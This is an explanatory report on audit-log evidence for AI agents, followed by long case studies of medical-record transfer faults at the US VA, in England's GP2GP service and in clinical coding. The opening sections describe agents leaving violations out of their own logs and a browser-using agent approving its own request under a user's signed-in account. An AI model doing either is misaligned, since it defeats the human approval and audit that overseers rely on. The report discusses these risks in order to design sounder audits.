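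### What the proof assumes

The lemma needs only two possible histories with the same records. Zhao and colleagues decide which histories are possible by making several assumptions about the people and systems that write the logs.

| Assumption | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| The agent and its team may leave out actions but never log one that didn't happen | An entry in the agent's log no longer proves that the agent sent an email |
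| Independent writers, such as the gateway, record accurately what passes through them | A wrong recipient in the gateway's log could create a false violation or hide a real one |
| The agent's team can't alter or forge the independent records | Those records may be no more reliable than the agent's own |
| An approval under a signed-in account came from the account's holder | A grant no longer proves that alvarez approved anything |
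| A log described as complete contains every event of its kind for the period | A missing grant no longer proves a violation |

Removing an assumption makes more histories possible. This can turn a definite verdict into "undecidable", but it can't settle a claim that was already undecidable.

Translation can break the first assumption even when everyone is honest. If a mapper writes two security events for one email, as it might in the OCSF example, the second event records an email that nobody sent. An auditor who looks for a separate grant for that event might report a false violation.

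The fourth assumption may not hold for agents that can operate a web browser in which the user is already signed in. Such an agent might be able to open the authorization server's page and approve its own request, and the server would log the approval under the user's name. Requesting approval through a notification on a separate phone makes this harder.

Independence is also a matter of degree. In the example, the IT department exports the gateway's log and the identity team exports the server's. Both are separate from the team that runs the agent, but all three are part of the same firm. An outside auditor in a dispute with that firm might reasonably want a record from someone outside it.

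Under these assumptions, the lemma implies that an agent's own log can never support the claim that every action complied, because the log would look the same if the agent had left out a violation. Experimental evidence is consistent with this, since a log kept outside the agent's software can expose omissions and fabrications that tamper-proofing the agent's own log does not.

### What a signature proves

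Companies often offer signed logs as proof of what an agent did. A signature shows who signed a set of data and whether anyone has changed it since. In a hash chain, each entry contains a hash of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain. Both protect a record's integrity, but they don't establish that it was true or complete, or that the reader will interpret it correctly.

In state E, the agent's log had a valid signature but was missing an email. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a system with the same limit. In tests on synthetic workloads, the full system detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different histories to different people. But the paper says the system doesn't aim for completeness, because an event may never reach the recorder. The system also can't guarantee that entries written after an attacker has taken over the computer are trustworthy.

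Translation makes signatures harder to use. A signature normally covers the exact bytes of a record, so it stops matching as soon as a collector renames a field. The collector can discard the original signature or sign its own output, but the new signature proves only that nobody has altered the translation. For tx-23, the signed output could contain approved=true, and the signature would still verify.

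The auditor needs the source record to check what "approved" means in the translated version. A firm can keep the source record with its original signature and put a hash of that record in the translation. The auditor can then confirm which source record the translation came from, compare the two and see that "approved" stood for a confirmation.

A signature is more useful if it covers the approval itself. *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends that the approval field contain a signature or token that ties the approver's identity to the specific action, instead of a line of text. For tx-19, that signature could cover alvarez's identity, the recipient and the attachment hash. A careless mapping could still drop the signature, but if the mapping kept it together with the signed data, an auditor could detect any change to the recipient.

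### The EU AI Act and the standards in preparation

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Under Article 14, the people overseeing these systems must be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of automation bias.

Zhao and colleagues report that an amending regulation of July 2026 changed when the two duties take effect. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include some uses in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent counts as high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to, so a firm's email agent may not be subject to either article.

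Even for a high-risk agent, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would prove that a person approved a particular email, or who should write them. A log of confirmations isn't enough to show compliance with Article 14, because an overseer can answer every prompt without ever understanding what the agent is doing.

Standards bodies are working out more detailed guidance. Zhao and colleagues give the status of four documents as of September 2026, and some may have moved on since then:

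| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | Final draft, at stage 50.20 since 28 August |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, as part of a European framework for trustworthy AI | "Under Approval" on 29 September |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Public documentation of AI models and datasets | First public draft, July |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Evaluation of AI systems | First public draft, August |

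The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a logging standard, let "controller" mean either a human or another agent. The final version may keep that ambiguity.

The first NIST draft covers models and datasets but not yet whole systems. Its templates therefore have no defined field for an approval step, although others may add one. A firm could replace a human reviewer with an automated one without changing its model documentation. In September, Zhao suggested to NIST that the templates include a question about what decides whether a model's proposed action takes effect.

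The second NIST draft includes a warning that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets", which matters when a firm relies on test scores to justify an automated reviewer. For example, the Codex reviewer's success rate on synthetic cases is evidence about its general ability, but an auditor can't use it to establish that the reviewer was right about a particular email or that a person approved that email.

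## Wrong medication identifiers sent between US veterans' record systems

US veterans can get care at any Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital, so clinicians at one hospital need to know what another has prescribed. In October 2020, VA began replacing its older health record system, VistA, with one from Cerner (now Oracle Health). By 2023, five sites used the new system and 166 medical centers still used VistA. For almost two and a half years, many prescriptions from sites using the new system reached VistA hospitals with another drug's identifier.

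VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the department's independent watchdog, learned of the fault while investigating a prescription backlog in Columbus, Ohio. Its *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) traces the fault to an error in Oracle Health's code.

### From a prescription to a safety check

VA gives every medication its own number, the VA Unique Identifier. The number has no meaning in itself, so software has to look up which drug it stands for. Both record systems use these numbers, and a prescription or allergy passes between them like this:

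1. A clinician at a new site prescribes a drug or records an allergy.
2. The new system sends the entry to the Health Data Repository, a database that collects clinical information from all of VA's record systems. For a prescription, the message includes the drug's number.
3. A clinician at an older hospital orders another drug for the same patient.
4. VistA fetches the patient's existing drugs and allergies from the repository and compares them with the new order.
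5. If it finds an interaction, an allergy or a duplicate, VistA warns the clinician.

The error affected step 2 for prescriptions that went through VA's mail-order pharmacy, which fills about 80% of VA's outpatient prescriptions. When the pharmacy processed two or more prescriptions together, the message could give different drugs the same number. Only the copy in the repository was wrong, so the new system still had the right information, and patients received the right medicines.

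Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Drug the patient takes | Number in the new system | Number in the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 1001 | 2002 |
| Atorvastatin | 2002 | 2002 |

A clinician at an older hospital now orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding in people who take warfarin. VistA would warn about the combination if it had the right numbers. But the wrong numbers have merged the values for warfarin and atorvastatin, so VistA finds atorvastatin twice and doesn't warn about warfarin.

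This record looks correct because 2002 is a real drug's number. VistA's safety check relied on the repository being accurate. The clinician also sees the same result whether the check misses a dangerous combination or correctly finds no danger.

Testing could have exposed the error before any patient was at risk. Oracle Health tested the software following a plan from the VA office in charge of the new system, but the plan covered only the transfer from the new system to the repository. According to *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* (2024), nobody verified that the data were accurate when VistA's users accessed them.

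### A false warning and a partial repair

Staff found the fault because of a false warning. On 31 March 2023, a clinician at an older hospital prescribed a drug for a patient who had also received care at a new site. VistA warned that the drug would interact with one the patient was already taking. Staff noticed that the two drugs don't interact, and later that day VA's specialists found that different medications had the same number. If the wrong number had only suppressed a warning, the clinician would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

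Oracle Health corrected the code on 7 April 2023. New prescriptions got the right identifiers after that, but the fix didn't correct records already in the repository. The oldest of these dated from 24 October 2020, when the first site, in Spokane, Washington, switched to the new system. In December 2023 the repository still had wrong data for about 120,000 patients.

Oracle Health could have resent the old data with the right numbers, but VA's pharmacy council withdrew its request for this in November 2023 because VA prescriptions are valid for at most a year and the last wrong ones would expire by 7 April 2024. The risk lasted beyond that date because safety checks still received expired prescriptions. The department told VA OIG that it was marking records inactive once they were 485 days old, so that safety checks would stop receiving them. The last wrong record would become inactive on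 5 August 2024, 16 months after the repair.

Until then, VA wanted clinicians at the older hospitals to check for interactions by hand whenever a patient had been to a new site. A VA leader told the inspectors that veterans commonly take 10 to 20 medications or more, so one new prescription could require 20 comparisons. Every site acknowledged receiving VA's June 2023 safety notice, but the inspectors found no process for confirming that frontline staff had read the warnings or were doing the checks.

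### Missing and outdated entries

While investigating the wrong numbers, VA also found missing, duplicated and incorrect medication and allergy entries in the same transfer. Allergy warnings could fail to appear or appear for the wrong drug, and a drug that a clinician had stopped could still look current in VistA.

The specification caused part of the problem. It defined the messages that the new system sent to the repository when a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but not messages for later changes, such as a clinician stopping the drug. Software could follow the specification exactly and still leave a stopped drug on the patient's list. The drug appears to be current because no message about the change arrives, so this is the kind of loss in which absence is read as a value. VA planned to introduce an updated interface in February 2025.

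Other mistakes were made before any transfer. In Columbus, nurses clicked a button labelled "complete" to record that they had finished reviewing a patient's medications, but the button made the medication order inactive. They unintentionally cancelled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients this way. Even a perfect transfer would have copied these cancellations.

### How many patients were exposed, and how many were harmed

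VA OIG gives several patient counts, which are easy to confuse:

| Group | Patients | What the figure establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Had a prescription or an allergy recorded at a new site by September 2023 | About 250,000 | They could be at risk if they went to an older hospital |
| Had wrong data from the mail-order fault in the repository | About 120,000 | A later safety check could use the wrong drug |
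| Were in the second group and got a prescription at an older hospital | About 67,000 | A check may already have used the wrong drug |
| Suffered harm because of a wrong number | No count | VA didn't know whether anyone had |

The 250,000 figure is the sum of about 190,000 patients with a prescription and 126,000 with an allergy, minus the 68,000 who had both. VA counted all of them as at risk because it couldn't tell which patients the various faults had affected. The report's conclusion describes the 250,000 as patients who received care at an older hospital, but the count in its findings isn't limited to those patients.

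The report describes in detail one patient whose care suffered. In spring 2023, a residential treatment program at an older hospital admitted a veteran who needed prednisone every day because a brain injury had left the body unable to make enough of the hormone cortisol. The latest prednisone prescription, from a new site, was missing from the data that a pharmacist used to prepare for the admission. A nurse practitioner reviewed the medications again on arrival, but the patient had memory problems and couldn't explain what some of them were for. The program didn't prescribe prednisone.

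On the fifth day the patient became withdrawn, then angry, and felt faint. The patient asked for prednisone, but a nurse said it wasn't on the list. The patient then found the prescription on a phone, went to an emergency room by ambulance, received the drug and returned that evening.

This case is good evidence that the faulty transfer could harm someone, but the direct problem was a missing prescription rather than a wrong medication identifier. The nurse practitioner had also overridden a false interaction warning from VistA about another of the patient's drugs. A clinician could have found the prednisone prescription in a separate viewer that shows records from both systems.

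Patients could have helped to catch such errors if they had known about them. In 2023 a VA review team drafted a letter that mentioned "some issues" with how the two systems communicate and asked patients to bring their medicines to appointments, but didn't explain the possible harm. The team emailed its plan to regional and hospital leaders in August, but the plan was marked as a draft, had no release date and assigned nobody to send the letter. In October a hospital leader told the inspectors that nothing had happened because it wasn't clear that the plan was final.

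VA agreed with all nine of the report's recommendations. It promised to tell patients about the risks and to keep exploring a "look-back" review of past care, but didn't commit to carrying one out.

### Orders in the unknown queue

Two years earlier, VA OIG's *New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022) described a different failure in the new system, in which orders for care kept their content but never reached the clinic meant to act on them.

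To order an appointment or a scan, a clinician had to choose a location from a menu. The system could deliver the order only if Cerner had mapped that kind of order to that location, but the menu also listed locations without that mapping. If the clinician chose one of those, the system accepted the order as successful and put it in a list called the unknown queue. Neither the clinician nor the clinic got any sign that something was wrong. VistA would have alerted the clinician and refused the order. Some transfers between family doctors in England label what they could not translate, so the reader can at least see that there is a problem.

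Four days after Spokane switched systems, a radiology technician reported lost orders because patients had asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Cerner's support staff found more than 2,000 lost orders the next day. By June 2021 the total had passed 11,000, of which 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 for other services.

VA's clinicians reviewed 1,286 of the cases and found 149 in which a patient had come to harm:

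| Level of harm | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 2 | A homeless patient at risk of suicide got no follow-up appointment, later called a crisis line with a plan to use a razor, and had to go into hospital |
| Moderate | 52 | A patient with swollen legs never got compression stockings and needed urgent care |
| Minor | 95 | A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment about treatment |

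"Minor" means that a patient had no injury, longer hospital stay or higher level of care, but it can still cover a serious delay. The patient whose diabetes appointment was delayed was diagnosed with kidney disease caused by diabetes shortly before the appointment took place, although the inspectors didn't attribute the disease to the wait.

Reviewers could count these harms because the queue kept a list of orders. They could look up each patient and determine how the delay had affected them. To count harms from the wrong drug numbers, they would have had to find safety checks that should have produced a warning but didn't, and then work out whether the patient had suffered as a result.

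Donald Remy, then VA's deputy secretary, disputed much of the report. He called the queue a failsafe that worked as designed and blamed most undelivered orders on human error. He also argued that the radiology orders shouldn't count, because they were for walk-in patients and clinicians had created them by mistake. VA OIG replied that staff still had to deal with each one. Even by Remy's count, 2,512 orders went unfilled. His letter also called the harm only potential, although VA's own clinicians had identified it.

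Remy's better argument for keeping the queue was that hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest opposed removing it, since they now knew how to use it and found that it made care safer. But a list of undelivered orders protects patients only if someone reads it, and until March 2022 VA staff couldn't get the list unless a Cerner employee sent it to them. The inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about the queue before the Spokane launch. Cerner maintained that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that leader didn't remember knowing about it.

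Cerner removed the unmapped locations from the menu in September 2021 and added a warning for clinicians in February 2022. In June 2022 the head of VA's modernization office told the inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had found 522 orders across six medical centers that morning. Remy's letter gives 28 as the average for Spokane alone, which may explain part of the difference.

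### What later reports found

In September 2022, VA OIG closed its recommendation to examine why Cerner hadn't told VA about the queue, marking it "not implemented". In February 2023, it accepted that VA had carried out the other recommendation, to evaluate the queue and the process for clearing it.

Between November 2024 and August 2025, VA OIG closed all nine recommendations on the medication faults as implemented. They included correcting the data, notifying patients and deciding whether to review past care for harm. Because VA could decide that no review was needed, the closures don't establish whether the wrong numbers harmed any patients, or how many.

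According to The Spokesman-Review, VA disclosed in 2023 that the new system as a whole had played a role in more than 4,400 cases of "known harms", and later confirmed that these included six deaths. VA didn't attribute these totals to the wrong drug numbers or the unknown queue, so they don't show how much harm either one caused.

VA had paused most launches of the new system in April 2023 and planned to resume them in April 2026. Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026) reports that 32 of the Inspector General's recommendations about the system were still not fully implemented that January. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that VA had not fully implemented 14 of GAO's 18 recommendations by August, on matters from cost estimates to operational testing (GAO, 2026). *VA raised Oracle's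 contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that VA nevertheless plans to double its rollout in 2027. The inspectors warned in 2022 that every hospital that adopts the system will need staff to keep checking the unknown queue.

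## Family doctors' records transferred between systems in England

Clinicians got no warning in VA's transfer that a drug's number was wrong. In England, the service that moves family doctors' records is supposed to flag failed translations. If the receiving system can't interpret an entry, it labels the entry "degraded" and keeps the original wording for a person to read.

Family doctors in England are called general practitioners (GPs), and most people register with one GP practice, which keeps their main medical record. When a patient changes practice, the GP2GP service moves the electronic part of that record. It transfers more than 100,000 records a month, according to NHS England's *GP2GP transferred in records processing*. The service's official page, *GP2GP* (2026), says that every practice uses it except when the old and new practices both use the SystmOne software, which has one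 central store of records.

A transfer has three stages:

1. Staff at the new practice register the patient and find them in a national database, which triggers a request to the old practice's system.
2. That system extracts the record and sends it, usually within a couple of minutes and without anyone at the old practice approving it.
3. The new practice files the record in its own system. If it hasn't done so after eight days, the old practice has to print a copy and send it with the paper notes.

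### Why two systems may not share a code

GP software stores most diagnoses, medicines and allergies as codes, so that programs can search for them and check new prescriptions against them. Around 2010, six suppliers sold GP systems in England, and Good Practice Guidelines' *GP2GP Electronic Record Transfer* counted three coding schemes for medicines alone. For other entries, some systems used one of two versions of the Read codes, a British scheme, and others used SNOMED CT, an international one. Suppliers and individual practices also had their own codes. A practice's own code has no match elsewhere, so it always degrades in a transfer.

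Allergies are harder to translate because systems also arrange them differently. Some systems use separate codes for the allergy, the reaction and the drug that caused it, while others use a single code for "allergy to penicillin". Paul Cundy, who co-chaired the GPs' joint IT committee, warned in Digital Health's *Allergies must be Read coded for GP2GP* that one system might hold a penicillin allergy in a form that another couldn't recognise. Translation tables could convert between the forms, but he considered them potentially unsafe.

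Transfers between two practices with the same supplier mostly avoid these problems. *GP2GP Degraded Records*, a help page for Cegedim Healthcare's Vision software, says that transfers from one Vision practice to another are unlikely to produce degraded records.

### What a degraded entry keeps

*GP2GP Supplementary Specification on Structured Degrade Handling* (McAvenue, 2006) defines degradation as a coded entry becoming uncoded, or less specifically coded, after another system imports it. The receiving system replaces the code with a "transfer-degraded" code for that type of entry and keeps the original text beside it. A person can still read the entry, but most programs can no longer use it.

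| Degraded entry | What stops working | What the new practice has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | Warnings when someone prescribes that drug | Enter the allergy again before prescribing anything |
| Medicine | Issuing or printing a prescription from the entry | Review it and prescribe afresh if the patient still needs it |
| Test result in an unfamiliar unit | Searches and graphs that use the number | Nothing, unless it needs the number |
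| Vaccination | Searches that count vaccinated patients | Code it again if it should count |
| Other history | Searches for that diagnosis or event | Correct it, delete it or leave it |

Suppliers had earlier handled degraded entries in their own ways, which worked only for a patient's first move. McAvenue describes a system that put them all in an attached document. If the patient moved again, the third practice's software might be unable to open the attachment, and its contents would be lost. Another system turned degraded entries into plain notes, so a patient with hundreds of past prescriptions arrived with hundreds of notes. The 2006 rules therefore require a degraded medicine entry to remain a medicine entry, with its dose and quantity, however many times the patient moves.

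The rules don't require the receiving system to keep the original code. Losing the code makes little difference to a doctor who can read "latex allergy", but it makes the record harder to repair later. If someone publishes a better translation table, the software may have only the words to work from.

### One penicillin allergy, from sender to receiver

An allergy that the software can't interpret is dangerous because it triggers no alert when a doctor prescribes. NHS Digital's *Allergies guidance* for GP Connect, a newer way of exchanging GP records, therefore counts a drug allergy as understood only if its code triggers prescribing alerts equivalent to those on the sending system. Otherwise, the receiving system must degrade the entry and block prescribing for that patient. GP2GP has the same block, and one degraded drug allergy stops every prescription, including those for unrelated medicines.

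Suppose a patient who once had a rash after taking penicillin moves to a practice with a different supplier. The last column of the table shows what happens if a doctor tries to prescribe co-amoxiclav, an antibiotic that contains a penicillin.

| Stage | The allergy entry | A prescription for co-amoxiclav |
|---|---|---|
| Old practice | Code for penicillin allergy; note about the rash | The software warns the doctor |
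| New practice, after filing | "Transfer-degraded drug allergy"; text "penicillin allergy"; note about the rash | The software blocks it, along with all other prescriptions |
| After a clinician enters it again | New system's code for the allergy, linked to penicillin | The software warns the doctor |

Cegedim Healthcare's *Processing Degraded Allergies and Adverse Reactions* explains how to re-enter a degraded entry in Vision. The clinician opens the entry, reads the old notes, chooses a code for the allergy and finds the drug in the system's dictionary. The form also has fields for the reaction, its severity and how certain the allergy is. The notes may lack some of these details, and Vision's help page suggests checking the type and extent of the reaction with the patient.

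Good Practice Guidelines also tells practices to delete the degraded entry once they have replaced it. Deleting it unlocks prescribing and saves the next practice from receiving both versions and having to sort them out again. Repeat medicines arrive switched off in any case, so a prescriber still has to review and authorise them.

The block makes someone deal with the allergy, but a hurried clinician could choose the general code "allergy to drug" and delete the degraded entry. Primary Care IT's *History of drug allergy* describes a test of a general code in EMIS, another widely used GP system. The test patient had a chloramphenicol allergy recorded under that code. EMIS displayed a warning when the tester prescribed amoxicillin, a different antibiotic, but showed none on screen for chloramphenicol itself.

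If an allergy arrives without an attached drug, Vision imports it without the label, as an ordinary "history of drug allergy" entry, according to Vision's *Processing Degraded Allergies and Adverse Reactions*. The block depends on the label, so it presumably doesn't apply to these entries. The doctor can see that the patient is allergic to some drug but gets no prompt to find out which.

The label also cannot catch a valid code with the wrong meaning, as in the VA case. NHS England's *Harm from incorrect recording of penicillin allergy as penicillamine allergy* (November 2025) gave GP practices and hospitals 12 months to find and correct records with this error. Penicillamine is a treatment for Wilson's disease and severe rheumatoid arthritis, not an antibiotic. Staff made the mistake when they entered the allergy, before any transfer, and GP2GP could then copy the wrong allergy unchanged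 from one practice to the next.

### How many entries degrade, and who repairs them

NHS England doesn't appear to have published how often entries degrade, per record or per transfer. Its yearly counts of SNOMED codes in GP records might give a rough idea, since the degraded labels are SNOMED codes. The Bennett Institute's *What Are the Top 10 Most Frequently Recorded Clinical Codes* (2026) reports that the 2024/25 data cover almost 12 billion recorded events. But a count of labels wouldn't show how many patients had a degraded allergy entry or how long those entries took to fix.

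NHS England may be able to get better figures from NHS Digital's *GP Registrations Management Information API*, a reporting system still in beta. Suppliers use it to send the type of each degraded entry, the original code and the reason it failed. Each report covers one patient's record, so NHS England could probably work out what share of records contain a degraded allergy. For privacy or other reasons, suppliers may not include anything that links a report to a particular transfer, so NHS England couldn't use the reports to check whether a practice had repaired the entry.

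The evidence on workload is mostly opinion. Digital Health's *Study raises issues with GP2GP records* (2012) describes a survey of 147 people at 146 practices by Beverley Ellis, Mary Hawking and colleagues. Most respondents thought that at least 75% of their own practice's records were accurate, but fewer than 20% thought the same of the records they received. One complained of "a huge amount of work to clean up the degraded entries". The survey measured what staff believed rather than how many errors there were, and people tend to trust their own records more. The researchers doubted that this bias explained the whole difference.

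Primary Care IT, which supports practices that use EMIS, acknowledges in *Degraded codes in EMIS Web* that the number of red labels might overwhelm summarisers, the staff who condense incoming records. It advises them to fix drug allergy entries as soon as possible and lets each practice decide how much of the rest to recode. Vision's *Processing Degraded Data* similarly allows staff to leave an entry degraded if it is useful to read and nobody needs to search for it.

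This is a sensible way to save time, but it leaves labels in the record that mean "nobody needs to do anything". Staff who see dozens of them may stop reading each one and miss an important diagnosis. Blocking prescriptions deals with that risk for drug allergies, because staff can't ignore the label for long. A degraded asthma diagnosis has no such protection, and a search for patients due an asthma review could omit that patient.

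Primary Care IT's *Correcting Vaccine Entries in patients records arriving via GP2GP (DEGRADE entries)* warns that searches miss degraded vaccinations, so vaccinated patients don't count towards a practice's performance targets. The practice therefore also has a financial reason to look for vaccinations labelled as degraded that it doesn't have for an old referral.

Under this design, the new practice has to deal with the problem, even when the old one caused it. Good Practice Guidelines strongly discourages practices from inventing codes, but a practice that does so may never see the resulting degraded entries, because they appear only after the patient has left. When GPs complained to Pulse about information lost between different suppliers' systems, the Department of Health replied that the software flagged the issue, so the receiving practice could amend the record.

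There seems to be no published case of a patient harmed because someone overlooked a degraded allergy. That is mildly reassuring, since the block has been in use for many years. But an incident report might record that a doctor prescribed a drug to an allergic patient and leave out the transfer that led to the error.

### From Read codes to SNOMED CT

Before practices began moving to SNOMED CT in 2018, GP2GP had to translate between coding schemes during transfers. *GP2GP R2.2 Requirements Specification* (Nossiter, Tett and Greenhalgh, 2014) lists six translation tables, one for each direction between each pair of schemes (SNOMED CT and the two versions of Read). Suppliers could use only these authorised tables. The NHS hadn't yet finished checking all six, but planned to do so before suppliers needed them.

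A system that translated a code had to send the original along with the translation. The receiving system had to store the translated code but could discard the original. If it discarded the original and the translation table later turned out to be wrong, the new practice had no original code to go back to.

A shared scheme should reduce the number of degraded entries, and NHS England expects SNOMED CT to deal with the differences in coding. In a report on SNOMED CT's safety, a subgroup of the GPs' IT committee (JGPITC) similarly argued that a common scheme removes the need for mapping, "which in itself introduces clinical safety risks". It also argued that SNOMED CT is expressive enough to let allergies transfer in coded form.

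But old entries still had to be mapped once, and earlier conversions had left faults behind. Good Practice Guidelines lists wrong codes from a flawed mapping exercise among the known errors in GP records. It also describes EMIS practices that had moved from an older version of Read to a newer one. Vision did not recognise some of the codes from that move and degraded them to text. These faults predate the move to SNOMED CT, so they show what can go wrong in such a conversion but not how often the SNOMED tables were wrong.

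Even when systems share a coding scheme, their prescribing checks may not all recognise the same codes. In its allergies guidance, NHS Digital expects allergy transfers to remain only partly reliable until all suppliers' checks use one agreed set of codes. Wrong codes are also easy to miss. The guidance itself gives two different SNOMED codes for an allergy to apixaban, a blood thinner, one in its explanation and another in the sample record below it, and both look equally plausible to a reader.

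### The service in 2025 and 2026

The biggest recent change is automatic filing. NHS Digital's *Auto-integration*, last edited in April 2025, describes how the new practice's system files an incoming record without waiting for staff. The system still creates tasks for degraded entries, and people still have to review the record. North East London ICB's *Auto Integration Wider Rollout within EMIS Practices* announced an April rollout to all EMIS practices and estimated that automatic filing would save 319,000 hours. In March 2026 the official GP2GP page still listed automatic filing among the year's work, so some suppliers may not have finished.

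Automatic filing gives clinicians the record sooner, which is safer than leaving a known allergy in an inbox. However, staff can no longer preview a record before accepting it. In the 2012 survey, 35% of respondents said their practice never checked records before importing them, so those practices would lose little. Other practices will depend more on the tasks for degraded entries.

The same list for 2026 includes monitoring degraded entries to find common causes. If a few codes account for most of these entries, suppliers could fix those translations once so that thousands of practices don't have to repair the entries themselves. The NHS England standard for GP2GP still includes McAvenue's 2006 rules.

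Newer suppliers can now join without implementing the old message format. NHS England's *GP2GP Requesting Adaptor*, a standard in effect since 6 October 2026, lets a system that uses GP Connect request records from one that uses GP2GP. This adds another conversion. GP Connect also uses the degraded label in a second way. Under its allergies guidance, systems should send any allergy that has ended as a "transfer-degraded drug allergy", even if the receiver would understand the original code.

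The label can therefore mean either "this system couldn't interpret the allergy" or "the patient no longer has it". The rest of the entry shows which meaning applies, because an ended allergy has the status "resolved" and arrives in a separate list. Software that read only the label could block prescriptions because of an allergy that ended years ago, and give clinicians another label to clear.

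## Measured errors in clinical documents, laboratory codes and pathology reports

Nobody seems to have published how often GP2GP entries degrade, but researchers have counted errors in the summaries that record systems produce for other hospitals, the codes that laboratories give to tests, and the forms that pathologists fill in after examining a tumour. Many of these errors would pass a check of format and permitted values.

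### Clinical summaries from 21 systems

The US government's Meaningful Use programme paid hospitals and doctors to use certified record systems. From 2014, those systems had to produce patient summaries in a standard format, the Consolidated Clinical Document Architecture (C-CDA). A summary contains coded entries that software can use, such as a diagnosis or a drug allergy, and text for people to read.

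In *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?* (2014), D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues tested whether one system could rely on another's summaries. They contacted 107 organisations and collected 91 documents about fictional patients from 21 systems. They inspected one document from each system by hand in seven areas, including allergies, medications and test results.

The team looked for errors, which break a mandatory rule of the standard, and for variations, where systems follow the rules but express or omit the same fact differently. They found 615 errors and variations, or about 29 per document. This count combines errors with permitted variations and includes a repeated problem only once in each area of a document, so it isn't an error rate.

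| Problem | Number found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optional data included or left out | 161 | Only one system recorded the patient's position during a blood pressure reading |
| Wrong or missing code | 142 | The code for penicillin beside the name "codeine" |
| Data in the wrong place, or with varying identifiers | 110 | A vaccine among the test results |
| Wrong data in a field | 97 | A dose of "40 mg" where the drug's code called for "1", meaning one tablet |
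| Same fact in different forms | 52 | "Every day" expressed in hours by one system and in days by another |
| Poor link between coded entry and text | 45 | A cough recorded as an allergic reaction, with no link to aspirin as the cause |
| Other | 8 | |

Some of these differences are harmless to a human reader, such as the 12 ways the team found of writing a telephone number, but a program needs a rule for each. Others could affect care. Some systems recorded an allergy to "aspirin 81 mg oral tablet" instead of aspirin. The code is valid, but a safety check that looked for that exact product would miss every other aspirin tablet.

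Empty optional fields are ambiguous. If a summary doesn't include when to take a drug, the receiving doctor can't tell whether the sender didn't know this or the sender's software never exports it.

Ten of the 21 documents passed the official validator, which the government used in certification, with no errors. D'Amore and colleagues also scored the documents with a tool that one of them had built, which checks whether codes and units are correct. The scores averaged 63%, ranged from 23% to 100%, and did not correlate with the validator's results.

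Several vendors told the team they had focused on passing the validator. Almost all said they had too few examples of how to express common clinical facts. The team expected real patients' documents to contain more problems than these samples, which vendors had volunteered or published. *C-CDAs — What are they good for?*, a later SMART Health IT post by the researchers, added that even people often couldn't work out what a summary meant. The study is twelve years old, so its counts don't describe systems on sale now.

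### Shared labels in cancer clinics

In *Quantitating and assessing interoperability between electronic health records*, Bernstam, Warner and colleagues (2022) compared record systems from five vendors, using data from 68 cancer clinics. They estimated how likely one clinic was to understand an unmodified entry from another for six medications and six laboratory tests that have accepted standards.

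Clinics with the same vendor scored 0.68 on average, and clinics with different vendors scored 0.22. Without weighting for the number of clinics that use each product, the scores were 0.57 and 0.20. Using the same product didn't guarantee a match, although two vendors' customers scored 0.93 and 0.98 among themselves.

These scores depend on a strict definition of "understand". According to Healthcare IT News' *Even using the same EHR vendor doesn't guarantee interoperability*, an entry counted as understood only if the receiving clinic used the same text string for it. If one clinic called a test "Hgb" and another called it "Hemoglobin", the entry would not count, though any doctor would recognise both names.

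Kuraitis and McNicoll, in *JAMIA Study Reports 22-68% Interoperability Across EHR Platforms*, disagree about whether this is a fair test. McNicoll, a former GP who works in medical informatics, objects that vendors never meant these internal labels to leave the system, and that their software converts them to a standard before sending. Kuraitis, a consultant, accepts the study's definition as practical. McNicoll's objection seems right if the test is meant to measure how much meaning survives an exchange. The 0.22 is better evidence of how much translation the vendors' software has to do.

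### One glucose test and its codes

LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes) is the main international set of codes for laboratory tests. Each code combines six attributes, including the substance measured and the type of sample. Glucose has separate codes for its mass in a volume of blood (2339-0), its mass in a volume of urine (2350-7) and its amount in moles in a volume of blood (15074-8). Choosing the wrong one can reverse what a result means, especially if a program relies on the code alone:

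| Wrong detail | What the laboratory measured | How someone would read it under the wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Specimen | 90 mg/dL in urine, which is abnormal | 90 mg/dL in blood, which is normal |
| Unit | 20 mmol/L in blood, which is very high | 20 mg/dL in blood, which is dangerously low |
| Method | 130 mg/dL from a finger-prick meter after fasting, a reason to order a laboratory test | 130 mg/dL from a laboratory after fasting, which is in the range for diabetes |

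Test manufacturers publish files that list the right LOINC code for each test on each instrument, so that laboratories don't have to choose. In 2020 the US health secretary ordered laboratories to use such a file for COVID-19 results. Cholan, Pappas and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding laboratory testing data*, compared the codes that five US medical centres and three manufacturers used for the same tests. The codes differed for 136 of 331 tests (41%).

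| Medical centre | Tests compared | Code differed from the manufacturer's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 108 (54%) |
| 2 | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| 3 | 28 | 5 (18%) |
| 4 | 29 | None listed |
| 5 | 57 | 14 (25%) |

The first centre accounts for most of the tests and 79% of the mismatches. Without it, the rate falls to 21%, so the overall rate of 41% is a poor guide to a typical laboratory. It still shows that publishing the files wasn't enough to make laboratories use the same codes. Three of the 14 COVID-19 tests had a different code, but 14 tests are too few to tell whether the order helped.

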